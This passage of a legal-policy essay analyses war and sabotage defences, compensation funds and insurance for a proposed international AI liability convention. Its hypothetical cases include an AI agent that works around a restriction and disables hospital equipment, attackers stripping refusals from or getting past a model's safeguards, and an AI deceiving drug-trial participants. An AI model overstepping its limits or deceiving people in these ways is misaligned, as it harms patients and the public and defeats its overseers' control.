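Weaponization is therefore near the bottom of one list and near the top of the other. The lists differ partly because Saeri and colleagues group cyberattacks with weapons. The size of the harm considered probably explains much of the rest. A software error could plausibly derail a train and kill 50 people, but it is easier to see how a weapon would kill a million people than how a software error would.

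A defence for deliberate attacks probably excludes a larger share of the biggest disasters than of the moderately large ones. Neither survey separates private attackers from states, or peace from war, so we can't use them to estimate what percentage of the risk a war clause would exclude.

### Six catastrophes under three sets of defences

This section assumes that an AI convention is in force, that the developer is the operator, and that victims can prove that the model contributed to their losses. It also assumes that drafters pair the safeguard-conditioned clause with the oil convention's war clause, because the safeguard-conditioned clause deals only with outsiders.

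- **Epidemic.** A man acting alone gets past the safeguards of a hosted model and, with its help, starts an epidemic that reaches several countries. The developer had tested the safeguards thoroughly and received no warning.
- **Published model.** A terrorist group with no continuing armed campaign removes the refusals from a highly capable open-weight model, then uses it to cut off the water supply of several cities. The developer had tested the model before publishing it, as carefully as its competitors test theirs.
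- **Grid attack in peacetime.** A foreign intelligence service steals a model and uses it to shut down a country's power grid in winter. The developer's security was as good as any in the industry.
- **Grid attack in war.** The same service uses the same stolen model on the same grid, but the two countries are at war.
- **Missile strike.** In a war, a missile destroys a data centre whose AI system dispatches ambulances for a whole region. The developer's software switches to a backup model that nobody has tested for this work, and it sends crews to the wrong addresses for a day.
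- **Undirected agent.** An AI agent that maintains hospital software in several countries works around a restriction to finish a routine task, and disables equipment in hundreds of hospitals. Nobody told it to.

| Catastrophe | Oil-type clause | Nuclear-type clause | Safeguard-conditioned clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | probably liable | liable | excused |
| Published model | probably liable | liable | disputed |
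| Grid attack in peacetime | probably liable | probably liable | disputed |
| Grid attack in war | excused | excused | excused |
| Missile strike | probably excused | probably liable | probably excused |
| Undirected agent | liable | liable | liable |

The safeguard-conditioned clause looks generous to developers here because every developer facing outsiders was careful. A developer that had missed an alert or protected a server poorly would have lost the defence.

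In the missile case, the oil-type and nuclear-type clauses lead to different results because the narrower nuclear wording lets the victims blame the untested backup. If the strike had only stopped the dispatch system, and patients had died because no ambulances came, the nuclear-type clause would probably excuse the developer too.

The defence depends on what caused the damage, not on who suffered it. In the wartime attack, if the grid also supplied a town in a neutral country, the people there would lose their claims against the developer too.

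Three of the other answers need more explanation.

**The epidemic under an oil-type clause.** When a technician used a hosted model to poison a water supply, the main dispute was whether a defeated safeguard counts as a contribution by the developer. An epidemic adds another dispute, because the death toll depends heavily on what other people do after the attack. Suppose a health ministry conceals the first cases for ten days to protect the tourist season, without intending anyone to fall ill. On a strict reading, deaths that an earlier warning would have prevented were not "wholly caused" by somebody who meant to cause damage, so the developer would be liable for them even if its safeguards were faultless.

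The developer would reply that officials mishandle every epidemic to some degree, and that the defence is worthless if any slow government response defeats it. A court could compromise by applying the test to each victim separately. The developer would then owe nothing to the family of a man who died in the first week, and full compensation, up to the cap, to the family of a woman infected in the third week. That result seems arbitrary, but it follows the wording fairly closely.

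The same argument would arise in most very large disasters, because a million deaths usually require several institutions to fail, even though a criminal can poison one well without anyone else making a mistake. Victims could therefore benefit most from the word "wholly" in the largest catastrophes, unless a court held that the original attack overwhelmed all other causes, as the Second Circuit did in the World Trade Center dust case.

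**The peacetime grid attack under a war clause.** The *Merck* decision suggests that the war defence would fail, but that case concerned malware that spread from an accounting program to ordinary businesses, whereas armies regularly attack power grids. International lawyers widely accept that a cyberattack can count as armed force if it destroys things and kills people as a bombing would. One use of armed force between states is enough to start an armed conflict, so on this view the attack could itself start the war that excuses the developer from liability.

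Lawyers are more divided about an attack that only switches the power off. A claim could then depend on whether the hackers burned out the transformers or just tripped the circuit breakers. A family left without heating would have a claim if the damage was easy to repair, but might have none if it was permanent. Victims would therefore get less after a worse attack, as they do under the Lloyd's exclusion for major cyberattacks.

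The developer would still probably lose, because it would usually have to prove that a state was responsible. But if the victim's government publicly called the attack an act of war, a court might accept that description, and all three sets of defences contain a war clause.

Under a safeguard-conditioned clause, the cells for published and stolen models both depend on whether courts judge "appropriate" measures by industry custom or by how dangerous the model is. Drafters could settle this for published models by stating that, above some level of danger, no precaution taken after the decision to publish is enough.

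### Would such a convention cover anything important?

A sceptic could argue that the AI catastrophes people fear most involve terrorists, hostile states and wars, so defences copied from existing conventions would excuse the developer in all of them and the convention would cover only minor accidents.

A nuclear-type clause clearly excuses the developer in only one of the table's cases, the wartime attack on the grid. The convention would still cover the epidemic, the published model and the undirected agent, and probably the peacetime grid attack. The sceptic is therefore wrong about this type of clause unless nearly all the catastrophic risk comes from war.

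The Forecasting Research Institute's participants ranked military systems second among the likely causes of a major disaster. But a scope exclusion for military AI could leave much of that risk outside the convention, even if its war defence were narrow. Negotiators who want to protect civilians from military AI should probably argue about the convention's scope before its defences.

The sceptic has a better argument against an oil-type clause, though it depends almost entirely on how courts read "wholly". If a defeated safeguard, weak security or the release of a dangerous model counts as a contribution, the developer is still liable for most misuse. If courts instead treat a determined attacker as the only cause that matters, the developer escapes liability in the epidemic, the published-model case and both attacks on the grid. It would probably escape liability in the missile case too,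 because of the war clause, and so be liable only in the case of the undirected agent.

Even then, the convention would cover AI pursuing its own goals, which the specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, not far below their figure for weapons and cyberattacks. It would also cover most errors in critical infrastructure, which the forecasters expected more often than deliberate weaponization. But by excluding engineered epidemics, it would leave out one of the two risks that the specialists rated highest.

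It would also excuse the party that those specialists consider most responsible. They rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks, and agreed particularly often about malicious use. Their ratings concern who should deal with the risks, not who should compensate victims, so they do not settle what the law should be. But they suggest that the specialists would not ignore a developer's conduct just because an attacker was guilty.

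A clause without the word "wholly" would make the sceptic's claim much more accurate. If any unlawful act by a user excused the developer, as it might under the shield the White House proposed for American states, the developer would not have to show that its safeguards worked. If the developer could also blame the AI system as a third party, the undirected agent would drop off the list, leaving very little. The existing treaties support neither change.

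Changing the burden of proof could do nearly as much damage and would attract less attention. After a major failure, investigators may be unable to tell whether an agent acted on its own or followed an instruction planted by an outsider. If victims had to prove that no outsider was involved, they would lose every such case.

Nobody can estimate in advance how much risk a safeguard-conditioned clause would exclude, because that depends on how good developers' precautions become. At present, victims could often defeat the defence by showing that the developer missed an alert or had weak security. As safeguards improve, the attacks that still succeed will tend to come from the most capable attackers, and the developer's defence is strongest in those cases. The clause could therefore apply to few incidents but to a large share of the worst ones.

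Some catastrophic risks would go uncompensated even if the convention had no defences, because claimants could not establish a claim in the first place. Concentration of power and competition between developers both rank high in the specialists' survey, but neither is an incident with identifiable victims and a loss that a court can measure. Tran makes a similar point about slow harms such as cultural erosion, which are often cumulative and hard to trace to a single company.

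For the largest disasters, a liability cap would leave more losses unpaid than most of these defences would. Suppose the epidemic kills a million people, and the state has set the developer's liability at the Paris Convention's minimum of 700 million euros. Under a nuclear-type clause, the developer would have no defence, but it would owe only 700 euros for each death. In a country without a cap, the families could claim their full losses, but they would have to share whatever the developer owned.

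## Who pays when the operator is excused

When a defence excuses the operator, victims go uncompensated only if nobody else has to pay. Depending on the treaty and the cause of the damage, a fund or a government may have to pay instead.

### What the oil funds pay

The 1992 Fund, the main IOPC Fund, tops up what the shipowner pays. It pays in the owner's place after sabotage, but not after an act of war. Under the convention text from the IOPC Funds, it must also pay for damage caused by natural disasters or neglected lighthouses, although either can excuse the owner.

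The 1992 Fund's limit for each incident is 203 million special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, including whatever the owner pays. The limit rises to 300.74 million SDR if three member states together receive at least 600 million tons of oil in a year. The newer Supplementary Fund raises the total to 750 million SDR, but only in states that have joined it. IOPC Funds' *Status of the 1992 Fund Convention and the Supplementary Fund Protocol* (2026) lists 122 members of the 1992 Fund and 33 of the Supplementary Fund in January 2026, with the Solomon Islands due to join both in November. Norway and Japan belong to both funds, Kenya and India only to the 1992 Fund, and the United States to neither.

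Oil importers finance both funds, mostly after a spill. For a large claim on the 1992 Fund, each importer pays in proportion to the oil it received in the calendar year before the incident. If importers in all the member states received 1.5 billion tons that year, raising 203 million SDR would cost them about 0.14 SDR a ton, or roughly 18 US cents. By 2025 the funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about a billion dollars.

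### One spill, three outcomes

Suppose an explosion sinks one of the largest tankers and the proven damage is 500 million SDR. That is about 660 million dollars at the exchange rate the IOPC Funds (2025) used.

| Payments in millions of SDR | Sabotage, state in both funds | Sabotage, state in the 1992 Fund only | Act of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1992 Fund | 203 | 203 | 0 |
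| Supplementary Fund | 297 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 203 | 0 |
| Share of each claim | 100% | 40.6% | 0% |

The sabotage columns assume that the owner proves an outsider wholly caused the damage. If he failed to prove it, his insurer would pay up to 89.77 million SDR, the cap for ships above about 140,000 gross tons. If the insurer paid the full cap, the 1992 Fund would pay 113.23 million instead of 203 million. The defence therefore shifts up to 89.77 million SDR of the compensation from shipowners' insurers to oil importers, without changing the victims' total in either state. The Kenyan fishing crew loses three-fifths of its claim because Kenya has not joined the second fund.

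When an act of war causes the damage, the 1992 Fund's own war clause excuses it from paying. The Supplementary Fund does not need such a clause, because it pays only claims that the 1992 Fund has recognised or been ordered by a court to accept. A Norwegian crew would receive full compensation if a criminal planted the explosives, but none if an enemy sailor did.

The 1992 Fund has to prove that the cause was war, so it pays the crew if investigators never find out who planted the explosives.

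That distinction may soon matter in practice. IOPC Funds' *The potential impact of sanctions on the international liability and compensation regime* (2026) warns that attackers are targeting more tankers outside the usual war zones. It estimates that the "dark" or "shadow" fleet, which evades sanctions to carry oil, has 600 to 1,100 ships, many of them old and badly insured. According to i-law, a senior official has confirmed that the funds would probably pay for a spill from an uninsured ship in this fleet unless hostilities caused the spill.

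If a mine sank a shadow-fleet tanker off a neutral coast, the fund would have a strong financial reason to blame a foreign navy. An AI convention that gave both the developer and its fund a war defence would create the same incentive after every large cyberattack. Victims would receive full compensation or none, depending on who was found to be behind the attack.

### Public money for nuclear accidents

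The nuclear treaties also have a second layer of compensation, but it depends on the operator being liable, whereas the oil fund pays because the owner is not. The Nuclear Energy Agency explains that the operator's state pays when the operator is liable but its insurance falls short, for example because the insurer is bankrupt. After a terrorist attack, the operator is still liable, so victims can turn to both the operator and the state. After an act of war, the operator owes nothing, so there is no shortfall for the state to cover. The extra public money under the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds to the Paris Convention, also covers only damage for which an operator is liable.

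Luhaibi, Bentria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exceptional Compensation for Nuclear Damage* that when war excuses the operator, the state alone must compensate all the victims. If national law has no rule on this, they would base the duty on general principles of public law and the state's obligation to keep people safe.

This is more convincing as a proposal than as an account of existing law. The article itself reports that negotiators of the 1997 Vienna amendments discussed making states liable in place of operators in exceptional cases but did not adopt the idea. The Paris commentary treats war as the state's responsibility but creates no claim against the state. Luhaibi and colleagues also recommend that Saudi Arabia write such a duty into its nuclear law, which would be less necessary if the duty were already clear.

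They also report the opposing view that a licence alone hardly obliges the state to compensate victims, since governments license explosives factories and gas works without promising to compensate the neighbours. Some opponents would accept a special tax on the nuclear industry in proportion to what the state might have to pay, though nobody has done the economic work to set the rate. The objection to state compensation also applies to AI, which most governments have not even licensed.

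An AI convention that copied the nuclear layers unchanged would therefore provide public money for terrorism damage but not for war damage. Drafters who want the state to pay for war damage would have to say so expressly.

### Compensation for the invasion of Kuwait

International law also requires a state that wages an unlawful war, or breaks the laws of war, to make reparation for the damage. It normally owes this to other states, so victims such as a fishing village or a hospital depend on their own government to press the claim. An international court can hear the case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. Governments sometimes set up a claims commission instead.

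The largest completed example followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The United Nations Security Council created a compensation commission in 1991, which received about 2.7 million claims totalling 352.5 billion dollars. The commission awarded 52.4 billion dollars for roughly 1.5 million of them, according to UN Geneva's *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022). That is about 15 cents for each dollar claimed, although some claimants no doubt asked for too much.

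The money came from Iraq's oil sales. The United Nations Compensation Commission at first took 30 percent of the proceeds, and by the end 3 percent (Rudaw). Payments stopped from October 2014 to April 2018, while Iraq was fighting Islamic State (The Daily Tribune, *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*). The largest award, 14.7 billion dollars, went to Kuwait's state oil company for the wells that departing Iraqi troops set on fire. The last payment was made in January 2022, and the commission then marked the end of its work, nearly 31 years after it began (United Nations Compensation Commission, 2023).

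The commission accepted losses from military operations by either side, so the owner of a bombed house did not have to show whose bomb it was. A similar rule would suit AI well. If two armies used AI agents against the same region's networks, a hospital whose systems failed could rarely prove which army's agent had broken them.

The rest of the arrangement would be hard to repeat, because Iraq had lost the war, no permanent member of the Security Council vetoed the plan, and oil exports are easy to tax. Even under those conditions, Iraq took three decades to pay.

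### The claims commission for Ukraine

Russia can veto Security Council resolutions, so Ukraine's supporters have used a treaty instead. Governments signed a Council of Europe convention in The Hague in December 2025 to create an International Claims Commission for Ukraine. The convention needs 25 ratifications to enter into force and had ten by 1 October 2026, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10 of required* (2026). About ten more countries had told Ukraine they planned to ratify soon.

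The commission will decide claims that victims file with a separate Register of Damage, which is already open. In late August and September 2026 the register began accepting several categories of claim from the Ukrainian state and from businesses (h.ua's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про Міжнародну компенсаційну комісію для України* (2026)).

The commission can decide claims, but it has no source of money like Iraq's oil revenue to pay them. The obvious source is the Russian central bank's frozen reserves, of which about 210 billion euros are in the European Union. In December 2025, however, EU leaders chose to borrow 90 billion euros for Ukraine instead of lending it money against those reserves. Claimants may receive an award against Russia with no date for payment.

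The scheme also covers only damage in Ukraine. If malware like NotPetya spread from there today, a company in New Jersey could not register its losses. Victims of a wartime AI attack could easily be in countries that neither army meant to reach, so a commission for them would have to define its scope by the attack rather than by territory.

### Why victims cannot simply sue the state

A hospital that loses its claim against an AI developer because of a war clause might sue the attacking government in the hospital's local court. The suit would usually fail, because international law gives states immunity from one another's courts. Most countries make an exception for commercial dealings, such as buying wheat, but military operations are the clearest case in which immunity still applies.

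The International Court of Justice applied this rule strictly in *Germany v. Italy* (2012). Italian courts had ordered Germany to compensate victims of massacres and forced labour in the Second World War. Germany did not deny that the acts were crimes, but the court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. The immunity applied despite the seriousness of the crimes, and even though some victims had no other way to obtain compensation.

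Victims of remote attacks may also be unable to sue the state responsible. Many countries let people sue a foreign state for injuries it causes on their territory. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man living in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his calls. An American appeal court rejected his claim because the American rule applied only if the whole wrong took place in the United States, and the people controlling the spyware were abroad. A foreign agency that used an AI model to break into a hospital would normally also operate from abroad, so its victims could face the same obstacle.

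American law makes another exception for states the government has designated as sponsors of terrorism. Victims have won very large judgments under it but collected little, because a separate immunity protects most of a foreign state's property. In 2015 Congress set up a fund for these victims, financed mainly by penalties on companies that broke sanctions. It has paid only part of what the courts awarded.

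### Who else victims can sue

Channelling can leave victims worse off once the operator has a defence, because the oil convention still bars claims against the charterer, the tanker's crew and others when the owner is excused. In the war example, suppose the charterer had carelessly sent the tanker through waters that everybody else was avoiding. The fishing crew would get nothing from the owner or the funds, and could sue the charterer only by proving intent or recklessness. The convention does not protect the person who planted the explosives, so the fishing crew could sue that person if they could find him.

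Victims of a wartime nuclear incident can still sue people other than the operator under ordinary law, but this probably has limited use. The Paris commentary refers to an "individual" and mentions only that person's acts "done with intent to cause damage". That would include an officer who ordered the shelling that caused the incident, but perhaps not a supplier whose faulty valve doubled the radiation released.

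Channelling protects a tanker's charterers from claims. In an AI convention it would probably protect many more companies, including cloud providers, firms that build products on a model, and the businesses that use those products. Suppose a developer is excused because of a wartime strike, but one of those firms had ignored warnings that its ambulance software failed badly without a connection. There is no good reason for that firm to keep its protection when no one is liable in its place. Drafters could lift the protection whenever a defence succeeds, but each of these firms would then want its own insurance for such cases, which channelling is meant to avoid.

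When the operator does pay, it can try to recover the money from whoever deliberately caused the damage. Its insurer can do the same if the policy allows it, and the 1992 Fund also keeps its right to pursue third parties. These claims will recover the most after thefts and extortion, which leave proceeds to seize, and very little after the attacks that kill the most people. After criminals extorted 75 bitcoins from an American fuel pipeline company in 2021, the FBI recovered nearly 64 of them within weeks. A poison gas attack leaves no comparable proceeds to recover.

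### What AI insurers exclude

A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so it pays nothing if a defence excuses the customer. The federal scheme for American reactors likewise excludes claims arising from an act of war from its definition of the liability it covers. Liability insurance helps victims only where the treaty denies the developer a defence, as a nuclear-type clause does for terrorism, and where an insurer will sell the cover.

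Some insurers have begun to withdraw cover for AI. In 2025 W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policy that applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November that W.R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to introduce such exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wordings for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

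These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI. If a convention channelled every claim to the developer, the exclusions would matter less, because victims would have no claim against those businesses. The developer's insurance would matter more, and it is small. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, less than half of the Paris Convention's minimum for a nuclear plant. Lloyd's of London's exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks could reduce such cover further.

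Withdrawals are not always permanent. When fighting spread in the Gulf in March 2026, UK P&I Club's *Circular 04.26 War Notice of Cancellation* (2026) removed war risks from some shipowners' and charterers' cover from midnight on 3 March. Two days later, *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages as Shipping Crisis* (Schuler, 2026) reported that insurers were still selling war cover one voyage at a time, so war was evidently insurable at some price. But a shipowner can keep a ship in port if the price is too high for the profit on one voyage, whereas a developer facing too high a price would have to switch off a model that answers millions of customers in many countries.

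### Governments as reinsurers

Where private cover has disappeared permanently, governments have often backed the insurers. After the Irish Republican Army bombed the City of London, British insurers set up Pool Re in 1993 and pay premiums into it. The Treasury lends it money if claims from a terrorist attack exhaust its funds. Pool Re covers commercial property, so it would do little for people poisoned in an attack.

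The United States created a broader programme after the September 11 attacks. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, once insured losses pass 200 million dollars, the government pays 80 percent of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to 100 billion dollars a year for the whole industry. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, so if a policy already excludes harm from AI, the terrorism cover can exclude it too. The government then has nothing to reinsure, and victims of an AI-assisted attack could fall outside the programme.

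The programme also pays only if the Treasury certifies an event as an act of terrorism, and the Treasury did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. For most kinds of insurance, it cannot certify an act that is part of a war declared by Congress. Here too, governments have been more willing to share the cost of terrorism than of war.

Trout's compulsory indemnity for AI developers goes further by making the government the insurer of last resort. Trout recommends spending the developers' fees on safety research, and letting developers' own contributions to each project influence how much public money it receives. This could well prevent some disasters, but no pool of money would build up. After a catastrophe, taxpayers in the developer's country would pay, and many of the victims might live elsewhere. A government might keep its promise to compensate foreigners if the bill were one billion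 dollars, but refuse if it were a trillion.

An indemnity of this kind covers only what a developer owes, so if a convention's war clause excused the developer from liability, the indemnity would pay nothing.

### Who could finance an AI fund

A fund can help victims when the developer has a defence only if it owes them compensation directly, as the 1992 Fund does. The most obvious contributors are the developers. American nuclear operators already have an arrangement of this type, in which, according to Luhaibi and colleagues, they pay no premiums in advance and contribute only after an accident. German energy companies agreed among themselves to guarantee 2.5 billion euros, each in proportion to its nuclear capacity.

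A pool needs enough members to spread a loss, though, and very few companies train frontier models. If five developers had to raise 5 billion dollars after an attack, each would owe a billion on average, possibly just as customers and investors were leaving all of them. They would also need a formula for dividing the cost, and AI has no measure as convenient as nuclear capacity.

The oil funds collect from customers instead of shipowners. Importers pay where the oil arrives, so the system works even if the country where the ship is registered does not take part. An AI fund could likewise collect from large businesses that buy AI services in its member states. If those businesses spent 200 billion dollars a year, a one-year charge of 2.5 percent would raise 5 billion. Kenya or Norway could join without waiting for the United States or China, whereas the aviation compensation fund of 2009 never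 started because too few countries with busy airports joined.

A charge on purchases would miss models that developers publish for free, although these can do as much harm. The fund could reach some of their users by also charging large customers of cloud computing, but most of those customers would be paying for risks they had nothing to do with. Oil importers are in much the same position, since they pay for spills from tankers they don't operate.

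Developers and customers are unlikely to agree to pay for war damage, so the money would probably have to come from states, perhaps in proportion to the size of their economies. States could recover some of it if the fund took over the claims of the people it paid and later presented those claims to a commission like the one for Kuwait. A fund backed by several governments could more easily wait thirty years for an aggressor to pay than a patient's family could.

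## Whether an AI convention should keep, narrow or drop the defences

Until somebody pays into a fund for AI disasters, each defence in an AI convention would leave victims with losses that developers would otherwise cover. Supporters and critics of the defences mostly accept this, but they disagree about how much misuse developers can prevent and how liability affects a company that cannot prevent all of it.

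### The case for keeping them

The argument for keeping the defences is that developers cannot stop determined attackers or armies, that nobody can insure the damage, and that war is a matter for states.

The American law professor Weil (2024) supports strict liability, but he concedes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that AI companies may be unable to keep out government hackers. He proposes security rules and direct government help rather than a defence. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) goes further, telling state legislators that a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over its use, which is true of published models but largely false of hosted ones.

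The problem is harder when a model's help looks harmless. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. Ramakrishnan thinks that almost no court would hold the developer liable in either case.

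These examples show that liability for misuse needs a limit, but the limit does not have to be a defence. A convention that covered only catastrophic losses, as Trout proposes, would leave out the stolen wallet. It might still cover the malware, so drafters would also need to require that the model gave the criminal more than general-purpose help. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Weil similarly would not make a developer pay merely because a generally useful model makes everyone more capable, including criminals.

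A developer that cannot stop every attacker can still stop some, and can decide not to release a model it cannot protect. The inability to stop every attacker justifies a defence only where nothing the developer could have done would have changed the outcome.

The premise about insurance has some support. Ramakrishnan argues that criminals can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways that insurers would struggle to cover the risk. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's Supreme Court relied partly on a similar worry when it declined to hold manufacturers of non-defective components liable for dangers in other companies' products.

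An insurer does not need to foresee every kind of crime if it knows the most it could have to pay. Trout proposes a liability cap, because premiums would be prohibitive without one, and includes no defence for misuse. Requiring notice is a simpler remedy than a defence for sudden cancellation of cover, which airlines suffered in 2001. According to the OECD commentary, the Paris Convention bars anyone from cancelling a nuclear operator's cover without giving the authorities at least two months' notice. If no insurer will sell cover at any price, a public guarantee can replace it.

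The premise that war is a matter for states bears on who should ultimately pay for the harm, but it does not justify leaving a patient harmed by a wartime AI failure without compensation. The existing war clauses remove the operator's liability without making a state liable instead. To be consistent with the premise, an AI convention would have to make a state pay whenever its war clause excused a developer. A government that rejected this duty could hardly defend the clause on the ground that war is its responsibility.

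### The case for dropping them

The arguments against the defences are that developers are best placed to prevent misuse, victims have no other defendant able to pay, and a defence removes the developer's reason to spend money on prevention.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that AI companies are best placed to find precautions because they design and test the models and decide how much safety research to do. Unhappy customers can influence a company by switching to a competitor, but strangers harmed by its model have no such influence. Trout adds that users become less able to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know more about them than users do.

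The argument is weaker when another organisation has changed the model. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer supplies its weights to a university, which carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. The university is better placed than the developer to prevent a wrong diagnosis. A convention could still make the developer pay the patient, then let it recover the money from the university. But the developer could not recover the money if somebody anonymous had retrained a published model.

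Weil himself does not want strict liability for all misuse. He helped design a Rhode Island bill that, in its sponsor's words, covers harm "that the user never intended" (Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025)). A later version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), makes the developer strictly liable only if no user, and no company that modified the system, intended the harmful conduct or negligently caused it. This exception is much wider than the oil convention's defence for malicious outsiders, because a user's carelessness is enough to rule out strict liability and leave the victim to rely on ordinary law.

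For misuse, Weil would hold a developer liable if it had left out a reasonable safeguard. If it had used every reasonable safeguard, he would ask whether training or releasing the model was socially beneficial overall. Ramakrishnan also wants developers to be liable for unreasonable conduct, and calls it indefensible to say that they should never be liable for enabling misuse. The AI researcher Andrew Ng comes close to saying that they never should be, arguing that liability should apply only to specific applications, not to the models they are built on.

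Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree mainly about how courts judge care. Weil expects courts to ask only whether a developer used established safety techniques. He points out that after a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can also find an activity itself too dangerous. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball, one judge said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they could not do so without substantial risk. Treaty drafters who condition a defence on "appropriate safety measures" can state that the decision whether to release the model counts as one, so they do not have to predict which approach courts would take.

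There is usually no other solvent defendant, because a dismissed technician or a small sect cannot pay billions of dollars. But this supports dropping a defence only if no fund would pay in the developer's place. A publicly financed fund would face Tran's objection about public losses and private profits. Weil objects that a nuclear-style scheme makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, whereas he mainly wants developers to prevent the disaster.

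A bill in Illinois would go far in the other direction by protecting a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that these harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people and more than $1 billion of property damage, even if the model helped somebody to make a biological weapon. The developer would also need a public safety plan, but the bill provides no means of enforcing it.

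OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that its approach reduces serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not matter in the law on highly dangerous activities. Experts also told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

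### What an $8 million precaution is worth

A defence can affect spending on safety. For example, a developer might host a model that has a 1 percent chance of helping an attacker cause $10 billion of damage. A better monitoring system would cost $8 million and halve that chance, reducing the public's expected losses from $100 million to $50 million.

| Liability rule | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Developer's saving | Worth $8 million to the developer? |
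|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no cap | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | yes |
| Strict liability, $1 billion cap | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | no |
| Full defence for misuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | no |
| $1 billion cap, and the precaution earns the defence | $10 million | $0 | $10 million | yes |

A developer whose liability is capped at $1 billion ignores the other $9 billion of damage, so the precaution is worth only $5 million to it, less than the precaution costs. If the precaution also gives the developer a defence, it removes the whole expected liability instead of half, and is again worth buying. Without the defence, the developer would buy the precaution only if the cap exceeded $1.6 billion.

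If the disaster happens, victims receive $10 billion without a cap and $1 billion with one. They receive nothing under a full defence, or under a conditional defence if the developer has taken the precaution. But the conditional defence makes a disaster less likely. Under the $1 billion cap, the developer skips the precaution, and the expected unpaid damage is $90 million (1 percent of $9 billion). Under the conditional defence, the developer takes the precaution, and the expected unpaid damage is $50 million (0.5 percent of $10 billion). The conditional defence is therefore better than the cap for the public as a whole, but worse for the people hurt in a disaster.

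The result depends on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful:

- **The developer can pay.** A company with less than $1.6 billion would not buy the precaution even without a cap, because it could not lose more than it has.
- **The court judges the precaution correctly.** If a careful developer thinks it has less than a 60 percent chance of proving the defence, the precaution saves it less than $8 million. The same is true if a careless developer has more than a 20 percent chance of being excused anyway.
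- **Liability is the only reason to spend.** In reality, a developer may also fear regulators or the loss of its customers, so it might buy the precaution even with a full defence.
- **The developer knows the odds.** Nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster this precisely, and an optimistic developer would spend too little under every rule.

A conditional defence also gives the developer no reason to do more than the court requires. If a further measure cost $5 million and halved the remaining risk, it would save the public $25 million, but a developer that already qualified for the defence would gain nothing by taking the measure.

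Drafters could avoid most of these problems by tying the cap, rather than the defence, to the safeguards. Suppose the cap is $1 billion for a developer that takes the precaution and $2 billion for one that does not. The precaution cuts the developer's expected liability from $20 million to $5 million, a saving of $15 million, so it is worth buying. If the disaster happens anyway, the victims still receive $1 billion. The 2009 aviation treaty on hijackings and similar attacks is loosely similar, since an airline can lose its cap if it was reckless.

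A fund could also restore some of the incentive. If a full defence excused the developer but five developers, including that one, shared the $10 billion bill equally through the fund, each would owe $2 billion. The precaution would then save the developer $10 million, more than it costs. The fund would not have this effect if taxpayers financed it or if hundreds of companies shared the bill.

### Ruinous liability

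The usual objection to dropping the defences is that liability for one attack could bankrupt a company. A hostile government could even use an American developer's model in an attack so that the victims' claims would bankrupt the developer.

A cap deals with both dangers, as long as it is low enough for the company and its insurers to survive. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could probably pay and require them to carry insurance, but expects that a cap far above $200 billion would produce little extra care and mainly make developers do less.

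Weil rejects a nuclear-style liability cap because he thinks nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. He wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through private insurance. If insurers and investors will not back a dangerous model, he thinks the developer should not deploy it.

A court still cannot collect more money than a company has, so Weil proposes charging developers extra when a small accident shows that a catastrophe could have happened. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected cost was $2 billion. The court would award each participant another $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the harm suffered.

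Weil would extend punitive damages to misuse that nearly caused a catastrophe, if the developer was liable for the misuse. A defence for outsiders' crimes could therefore block these claims too. Punitive damages would be difficult to put into a treaty in any case, because courts in many countries do not award them.

Ramakrishnan sees bankruptcy as an argument against strict liability itself. A company that will lose everything in a $1 trillion disaster has no financial reason to avoid a $5 trillion one. A rule that excuses careful companies gives it a reason, because better precautions might save it.

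Ramakrishnan's own figures show how far that incentive goes. A company with $5 billion of assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
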